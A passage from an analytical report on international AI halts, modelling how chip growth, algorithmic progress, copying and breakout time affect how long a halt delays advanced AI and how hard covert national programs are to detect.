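
In Gan's model, a leader keeps installing chips during a temporary halt and makes up some of the lost time afterwards. After a 12-month halt at the Automated Coder, it has four times the chips and twice the research capacity. It reaches TED-AI in month 23 instead of month 18, so the year-long halt delays it by only five months.

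The next table applies the same equations to halts of different lengths. The outsider is again level with the frontier, with k = 10 and capacity that doubles every year.

| Length of halt | Leader reaches TED-AI | Outsider reaches TED-AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 20.4 | Month 33.1 | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | Month 23.2 | Month 33.1 | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | Month 33.1 | 12.5 months |
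| 36 months | Month 39.6 | Month 33.1 | 15.1 months |
| Permanent | Never | Month 33.1 | 15.1 months |

Extending the halt beyond about 28 months adds no further delay, because the outsider then arrives before the leader. A government that wanted more delay would have to slow the outsider.

The short halts achieve so little because the leader keeps accumulating chips during them. If its stock stayed fixed during a 12-month halt and then resumed growing as before, the halt would delay the leader by the full 12 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends.

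### Less warning as the halt goes on

Chips also accumulate when every developer observes the halt. The capability gap between two rivals then stays fixed, but either could close it sooner by breaking the agreement. Gan calculates how long a secret program would need for several possible start dates. The third and fourth columns each change one feature of the rivalry.

| Months into the halt | Follower six months behind catches up | Same follower, with no copying | Rival equal to the leader reaches TED-AI |
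|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 3.3 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | 6.5 months |

In the second column, the follower gets most of its early progress from copying the leader, which extra chips don't speed up, so its catch-up time roughly halves over two years. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research benefits more from the new chips, and its catch-up time falls by nearly three quarters.

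Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret program would be fast enough at the start of the halt, but a year later the follower in the second column would overtake the frozen leader before they found it. This decline in catch-up time hardly depends on how fast AI would have progressed without the halt. When Gan doubles the full-speed journey to 36 months, the catch-up time after two years rises only from 5.7 to 5.8 months.

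Faster monitoring costs more, so a halt can become too expensive to police. In Gan's example, neither country will pay for enough monitoring once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the halt. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, it would happen after 11 months. The example shows how strongly the growth of compute affects the result, but Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the dates can't be used to predict how long a real agreement would last.

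The reference case shows why a country that intends to cheat might comply at first. An outsider that is level with the frontier needs 33 months to reach TED-AI if it starts on the first day of the halt. If it waits a year while its chips accumulate, it needs 23.5 months from when it starts. It reaches TED-AI about 2.5 months later, but inspectors have about 9.5 months less to catch it.

These figures assume that the cheating program can use the new chips. A covert project with a fixed hidden stock of chips gains nothing from those in audited data centers unless its government openly breaks the agreement and seizes them. Tom Davidson has criticized Plan A for this risk, calling the compute it adds "dry tinder" that a government could quickly redirect to AI research if the rules collapsed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft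 treaty of November 2025, would let its governing council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. That would slow the decline in warning time, but countries would give up some of the benefits of running today's AI more widely.

### When smaller holders of chips start to matter

As methods improve during a halt, a group of chips that was too small to matter at the start can become dangerous. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs above 10^22, and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could still reach the 10^24 limit, but it would take two years at half its peak speed.

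The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take a third as much next year, and 16 H100s could train it in eight months. After two years they would need 81 days, and after a little over four years about a week. By then the training run would fall below the level that requires approval. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year instead, the run would fall below that level in two years.

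To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the treaty's technical body would have to lower the limits every year. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, but a permanent change would need the agreement of the United States and China. With threefold progress each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. According to the draft, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring them might be impossible.

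The draft sets the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP, a little under the training compute of near-frontier models in August 2025. Dangerous models were expected to need more than that, and the lower threshold leaves a margin for better algorithms. To see how long a halt could rely on inspectors finding large data centers, suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP when the halt starts and that a cheater trains for six months. At the efficiency assumed in the draft, the cheater would need 64,000 H100s.

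| Years since the halt | H100s needed, threefold yearly progress | H100s needed, tenfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 | 21,000 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 7,100 | 640 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 64 |
| 4 | 790 | 6 |
| 5 | 260 | 1 |

According to the draft treaty, a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. It is unclear whether inspectors could find 1,000 chips, and fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. In this example, the number of chips needed falls below 1,000 in just under four years at threefold progress and in less than two at tenfold.

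Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. If researchers found a similar improvement one year into the halt, the number of chips needed would fall from 21,000 to 3,000 as soon as others learned of it, and a yearly schedule for lowering the limits would be too slow.

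Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, particularly if it restricts research. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, which is within the range the AI Futures Project imagined for a small covert project, the cheat would still need 8,400 chips after five years. In a halt of several years, restricting research may therefore do more to keep small holders of chips from succeeding than searching harder for hidden clusters.

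The table includes only the final training run. Finding better methods also requires experiments and skilled people, but a small holder can skip most of that work if a large developer publishes the methods. The strongest outsider may have only a tenth of the old leader's research compute, yet its discoveries could help many weaker groups. The value of k doesn't reflect this, because it describes one program, while the number of groups that could reach a milestone grows as the compute requirement falls. The draft treaty predicts that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with the frontier a couple of years after the United States and China stopped.

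Holders of small clusters can also start from existing models. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. But 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, so the cap on unmonitored clusters gives weaker protection against further training from the start of a halt.

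### How much breakout time to leave

A proposal written before a US–China summit planned for September 2026 would limit AI by breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to a dangerous one. The standard comes from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The limit could exclude a model that is harmless in itself, because the model would help a cheater build a dangerous successor before anyone could respond.

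The argument depends on AI speeding up its own development. In Gan's scenario, the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale between the two takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A limit at the halfway point would therefore leave far less than half the original breakout time.

The next table applies the formula for T to halts that start at different points, with TED-AI as the milestone. In each row, the outsider is level with the frontier and has a tenth of the leader's research compute on the day of the halt.

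| Start of the halt | Time left at full speed | Breakout time, capacity doubling yearly | Delay, capacity doubling yearly | Delay, capacity frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the Automated Coder | 30 months | 48 months | 18 months | 18.7 years |
| At the Automated Coder | 18 months | 33 months | 15 months | 6.8 years |
| 6 months after | 12 months | 25 months | 13 months | 3.6 years |
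| 12 months after | 6 months | 14 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 15 months after | 3 months | 8 months | 5 months | 7 months |

The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years because any estimate is likely to have large errors, and the goal is to be confident of at least one year, enough for slow institutions to react. In the reference case, a halt that begins within six months of the Automated Coder meets the target, but one that begins six months later doesn't.

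Starting the halt a year after the Automated Coder arrives, instead of when it arrives, greatly shortens the breakout time. For the outsider to take 33 months from the later point, k would have to be about 195 instead of 10, so the outsider could have only a twentieth as many chips. As the proposal suggests, tighter controls on chips can compensate for a higher permitted capability, but on these assumptions they would have to be much tighter to make up for starting a year later.

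The last column shows that an early start adds the most delay if the halt also cuts off new chips. Starting a year before the Automated Coder, rather than when it arrives, adds almost 12 years if the outsider's capacity is frozen, but less than three months if its capacity doubles every year. The longest delays in the frozen case are unrealistic, since over nearly two decades the outsider would probably find more chips or a method that needs less compute. But the difference suggests that a government able to halt early should put much of its effort into controlling the supply of chips.

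In September 2026, the proposal's author thought that AI able to improve itself without human help was one to two years away. If that was right and a halt had begun then, an outsider with k = 10 would have needed 25 to 41 months to build such AI, which meets the target even with the best existing models permitted. A Chinese national project that pooled two thirds of the country's chips, with k = 1.7, would have needed only 14 to 28 months. Whether existing models were already too capable for a safe halt therefore depended on who stayed outside it.

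Destroying the weights of the most capable models could lengthen the delay by moving everyone's starting point back. In the row for a halt 12 months after the Automated Coder, undoing six months of progress would raise the breakout time from 14 months to 20. But deletion can't move the starting point back much more than about three to seven months, because open-weight models are only that far behind the frontier and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also wouldn't erase what researchers had learned.

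### Starting before the Automated Coder

Plan A begins about a year before the Automated Coder milestone. A member of the AI Futures Project said that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts at that milestone or later, and that starting well before Plan A does would be even better. Once AI has automated coding, a hidden project can use it to make up for some of the researchers it couldn't recruit. If the deal starts earlier, the project has weaker AI and more work left to do.

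The people who wrote the draft treaty also argue that a later halt would be harder to verify. If developers stop before they have built AI that can substantially automate AI research, inspectors mostly need to detect new training runs. If they stop later, inspectors also have to make sure nobody is using existing models for forbidden research, which is harder because the same chips and models may be serving ordinary customers. Waiting to halt also gives governments time to build secret AI facilities, which the treaty's drafters thought probably did not exist in 2025.

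Waiting has some advantages. The same member of the AI Futures Project thought governments would be more willing to act once AI had larger effects on the world, and so favored pursuing an early deal while preparing for a later one. More capable AI may also be better at safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines this with a 12-month halt that moves research compute into safety. In its main scenario, the best time to start the halt is at the Automated Coder, and starting then cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 15 percent.

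The best date to start a halt moves about nine months later if, by TED-AI, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learned at the Automated Coder no longer applies. In that case, waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate halt. These percentages depend on assumed risks, but the benefit of waiting is small even under assumptions that favor it. In the reference case, a nine-month wait would also shorten the longest delay a halt could produce, from 15 months to 11.

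A short halt can produce more delay if it starts later. A 12-month halt at the Automated Coder delays TED-AI by five months, because the leader still has a long way to go and can use its accumulated chips to recover lost time. Starting the same halt a year later delays TED-AI by more than eight months, with the outsider reaching it just before the leader. A government that can secure only a one-year halt may therefore gain more calendar time by waiting, but more dangerous AI would already be in use when the halt began, and breakout time would be only 14 months.

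## How far the estimates move when the assumptions change

The table applies each model to the reference case, in which the strongest outsider has a tenth of the leader's former research compute (k = 10). Where a model needs a milestone, the table uses one the leader would have reached in 18 months, Gan's figure for the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed.

| Model and assumption | What the result measures | Result |
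|---|---|---|
| Lag formula, outsider's chips grow as fast as the leader's would have | Delay | 10 months |
| Lag formula, no new chips | Delay | 4.3 years |
| Proportional law of Whitfill and colleagues, chips grow as fast | Delay | 18 months |
| Square-root research law, chips grow as fast | Delay | 15 months |
| Square-root research law, no new chips | Delay | 6.8 years |
| Gan's diffusion model, outsider starts six months behind | Catch-up time | 8.5 months |
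| The same model | Delay | 17 months |
| Cobb-Douglas research function, outsider has half the talent | Speed of algorithmic research relative to the leader | 22 percent |
| Simulated tenfold cut, inputs frozen | Slowdown factor, N | 6 (3.5 to 8) |

Averaging these results makes no sense because they measure different things. The catch-up time of 8.5 months covers only the return to the capability the world had on the day of the halt. N is a unitless multiplier, applied to a time that has to be obtained separately. Here the leader would have needed 32 months with frozen inputs, so N = 6 means the outsider needs 190 months and the delay is about 14 years.

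Only the delays are comparable. If the outsider's stock of chips grows as fast as the leader's would have, the delays in the table range from 10 to 18 months. If the outsider gets no new chips, they range from 4.3 to 14 years.

### Copying and independent research

Gan derives two rules for small changes from the constant-speed version of the diffusion model. Cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent lengthens the catch-up time by 1 percent of the raw lead, and cutting diffusion by 1 percent lengthens it by 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both the lead and the difference are six months, so a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

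The relative effects of diffusion and own research depend on the size of the lead. If the lead is four months and catching up still takes 12 months, a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months and the same cut in own research adds about 0.4. With a lead of eight months, the two figures swap.

Gan also tests larger changes in the full model, but doesn't report how long they delay TED-AI. The last column of the next table gives those delays, calculated by running the same equations until TED-AI is reached and assuming the leader never restarts.

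| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Delay of TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 30 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 30 months |
| Own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 35 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 56 months |

Halving diffusion adds the most to the catch-up time but less than half a month to the delay, because the follower has nobody to copy once it catches up, and a follower that catches up three months later has more chips by then. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds the least to the catch-up time and the most to the delay, because slower growth matters more as the years pass. A government that wants to keep its lead through a one-year halt would therefore focus on protecting algorithms, while one that wants to postpone TED-AI would focus on chips.

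These results apply if a policy weakens diffusion. If diffusion had always been weaker than Gan assumed, the effect would be the opposite, because a follower that stayed six months behind the leader with less copying must have been doing more of its own research and would catch up sooner.

| Share of early progress from diffusion | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Delay of TED-AI |
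|---|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 13 percent | 12.0 months | 30 months |
| 61 percent | 27 percent | 9.1 months | 19 months |
| 41 percent | 42 percent | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| None | 71 percent | 6.0 months | 6 months |
| None, with the leader's compute | 100 percent | 4.4 months | 2 months |

The lead is six months in every row. In the last row, the follower catches up in less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. A permanent halt by the leader would therefore delay TED-AI by less than two months.

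Under the square-root law, a follower whose own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's pace has k = 5.7, almost exactly the central estimate for China. Taking the chip count at face value therefore cuts the delay from 30 months to 13, even though the observed lead is the same.

### Research speed and the growth of chips

The next table shows T, the time an outsider needs if it starts level with the leader, calculated for the median N and both ends of its 80 percent interval. Subtracting 18 months from T gives the delay.

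| N | Capacity doubles every year | Capacity doubles every six months | Capacity frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 35 months | 28 months | 111 months |
| 6 | 43 months | 33 months | 190 months |
| 8 | 48 months | 35 months | 253 months |

Varying N across its whole interval moves the arrival date by only 13 months if the outsider's research capacity doubles every year, but by almost 12 years if that capacity stays constant.

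The middle column assumes that the leader's capacity would also have doubled every six months and that the leader would still have needed 18 months. For N = 6, the delay is then 15 months instead of 25. Holding the amount of research fixed, rather than the 18 months, changes the delay only slightly, to 14 months, because the leader would finish in 13 months and the outsider in 27.

The first column probably overstates the outsider's delay when N is high. If only compute holds the outsider back, its delay can't exceed the 20 months that compute takes to grow tenfold at Gan's rate, but the column gives 25 months for N = 6 and 30 months for N = 8. Those figures are inconsistent because they combine a high N, which implies that research depends heavily on compute, with capacity growth too slow for that to be true. If N is 6 because speed rises as compute to the power 0.78, capacity doubles about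 every eight months and the delay is 18 months.

Raising the research elasticity ε from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises N from 3.2 to 10, but it also makes each new chip more valuable to the outsider. When chips grow equally fast, these effects partly cancel, and the delay rises only from 15 to 19 months. With no new chips, only the first effect remains, and the delay rises from 6.8 to 49 years.

### Where the uncertainty in N comes from

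The researcher who ran the simulations attributes most of the uncertainty in N to uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving now. The other main source is ε, the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to experimental compute. The AI Futures Project estimated ε by polling AI researchers. It assumes a value of 0.4, which means that ten times as much experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive. The median of N = 6 implies a higher ε, about 0.62, for the later stages of AI development.

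In the approximate formula for N, past algorithmic progress enters through β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If progress was slow even though the field's inputs grew fast, ideas must be rapidly getting harder to find, and the outsider can't easily make up for smaller training runs with better methods.

| Past algorithmic progress | β | N if ε = 0.4 | N if ε = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
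| 1.6-fold a year | 1.6 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 3-fold | 0.7 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.33 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 50-fold | 0.19 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

These combinations cover nearly the same range as the simulations. With ε = 0.62, no rate of progress brings N below 4.2, so values at the bottom of the simulated interval also require a lower elasticity.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The researcher warns that at present the elasticity may not stay constant over a tenfold change. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the model's forecasters moved a median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of factors outside the model, mainly unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

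### Algorithmic progress

Faster algorithmic progress would let the outsider catch up sooner, but only if the outsider can sustain that progress alone. Published estimates of the rate vary. Epoch AI lists a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that obtained sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold yearly progress with three different methods. With no new chips, those rates would close a tenfold gap in 15, 12 and nine months.

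The rate also depends on whether someone else has already reached the capability. MIRI's overall guess for catch-up progress is twentyfold for the year after December 2025, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. A tenfold gap would take 3.3 years to close at the low end of that interval and five months at the high end. A commenter on MIRI's post thought the estimates of catch-up progress were too high.

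Once the outsider passes the leader's last model, it has to find new methods itself. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to estimate how much slower progress would be without growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold along the actual path of training compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every seven months with growing compute and every 13 months without it. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, and without that switch the doubling time would be much longer.

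The original calculation may understate how much progress depends on scale. It assumes that the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model for each input, gives a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought cites later papers, one of which found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute. There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, but it seems to work poorly on models below a certain size.

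An outsider with a tenth of a modern leader's compute is still much better placed than an academic lab. In Epoch AI's small-scale tests, three methods that work at any scale together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The largest advances, which need a lot of compute, have given gains of 10 to 50 times or more. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. The reply was that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. The outsider in the reference case has 100,000 H100e for research, enough to run 200 experiments of 500 chips each at once. It could find many methods that an academic lab would miss, though it would test fewer ideas than the leader did.

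An outsider with no new chips, improving at MIRI's twentyfold rate, matches the leader's last model in nine months and then has to advance alone. In the lag model, the leader would have multiplied its effective compute 58-fold over the next 18 months. At threefold yearly progress, the outsider needs another 3.7 years to make the same gain, and the delay is three years. If its efficiency doubles only every 13 months, it needs 6.3 years and the delay is 5.6 years. The rate of progress beyond the frontier therefore affects the delay more than the catch-up rate does. It is also harder to measure, because observations of followers mostly concern work that others have already done.

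Forethought also gives a reason why progress at constant compute could be faster than in the past. If larger training runs make new kinds of methods possible, a developer that stays at today's scale may have many methods left to try, and data on small models can't rule this out.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption from a baseline of k = 10, a square-root law and a milestone 18 months away, in which the outsider is level with the leader on the day of the halt. The row on algorithmic progress uses the lag formula because the square-root model has no separate term for algorithmic progress.

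| Assumption | Range | Delay, chips grow as fast as the leader's | Delay, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | 15 months | 6.8 years |
| Reduction factor, k | 1.7 to 17 | 3 to 19 months | 1.9 to 9.4 years |
| Research elasticity, ε | 0.25 to 1 | 10 to 19 months | 2 to 49 years |
| Time the leader still needed | 9 to 36 months | 11 to 18 months | 2.4 to 29 years |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 10-fold to 1.6-fold | 7 to 13 months | 2.1 to 10 years |

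The outsider's supply of new chips matters most. Cutting it off, with nothing else changed, raises the delay from 15 months to nearly seven years, but if the supply grows by just 20 percent a year, the delay is 56 months. The other assumptions also matter more without new chips. Every row then moves the delay by at least seven years, compared with at most 16 months with equal growth in chips.

If the chip supply keeps growing, k is the second most important assumption, because a national project that pooled China's chips would erase most of the delay. The split between copying and independent research ranks alongside k, since both determine how strong the outsider is on its own. For an outsider with a six-month lag, changing only that split cut the delay from 30 months to six.

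If the outsider gets no new chips, the elasticity has the second-largest effect on the estimate, and the time the leader still needed has the third-largest. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts of the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. The upper tail therefore extends well beyond the 36 months in the table.

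In the AI Futures Project's own model, the delay also depends heavily on when everyone's compute stops growing. With the parameters of the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, stopping growth at the start of 2027 delays the Automated Coder milestone from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delays the milestone by only about a year, to March 2031, but getting from there to superintelligence then takes four years instead of 16 months.

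Starting six months behind has a small effect by comparison, raising the delay from 15 months to 17 in Gan's equations with k = 10. An error of a few months in published estimates of China's lag matters much less than an error in what the lag implies about China's own research.

### Uncertain numbers and disagreements about form

Better measurement could narrow some of these ranges. Inspectors can count chips, and developers could report how much compute they use for experiments. Other disagreements are about which equations to use, and more precise inputs don't resolve them.

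One assumption is how easily researchers can make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one in its baseline model, meaning they substitute easily for each other, but below one in a version that accounts for the size of frontier experiments. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 more than doubles the research speed of a developer outside the halt that has the leader's talent and a tenth of its compute.

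A bigger disagreement is over whether AI systems can speed up research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume they cannot. The AI Futures Project's model allows AI systems to get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, and each improvement can lead to more. With one forecaster's parameters, there is a 38 percent chance that this process alone would accelerate progress. In that case, a developer outside the halt with frozen compute could arrive years earlier than the last column of the table suggests.

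When the AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 model, its median date for full automation of coding became three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the change to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, and says this improvement changed the group's views more than new evidence did.

An 80 percent interval for N reflects uncertainty about the parameters in one set of equations, but not the chance that those equations are wrong. The interval for a real halt should therefore be wider, especially if the outsider's chip stock is frozen. The choice of equations matters less if that stock is growing, because the delay in the reference case is less than two years in every model that gives one.
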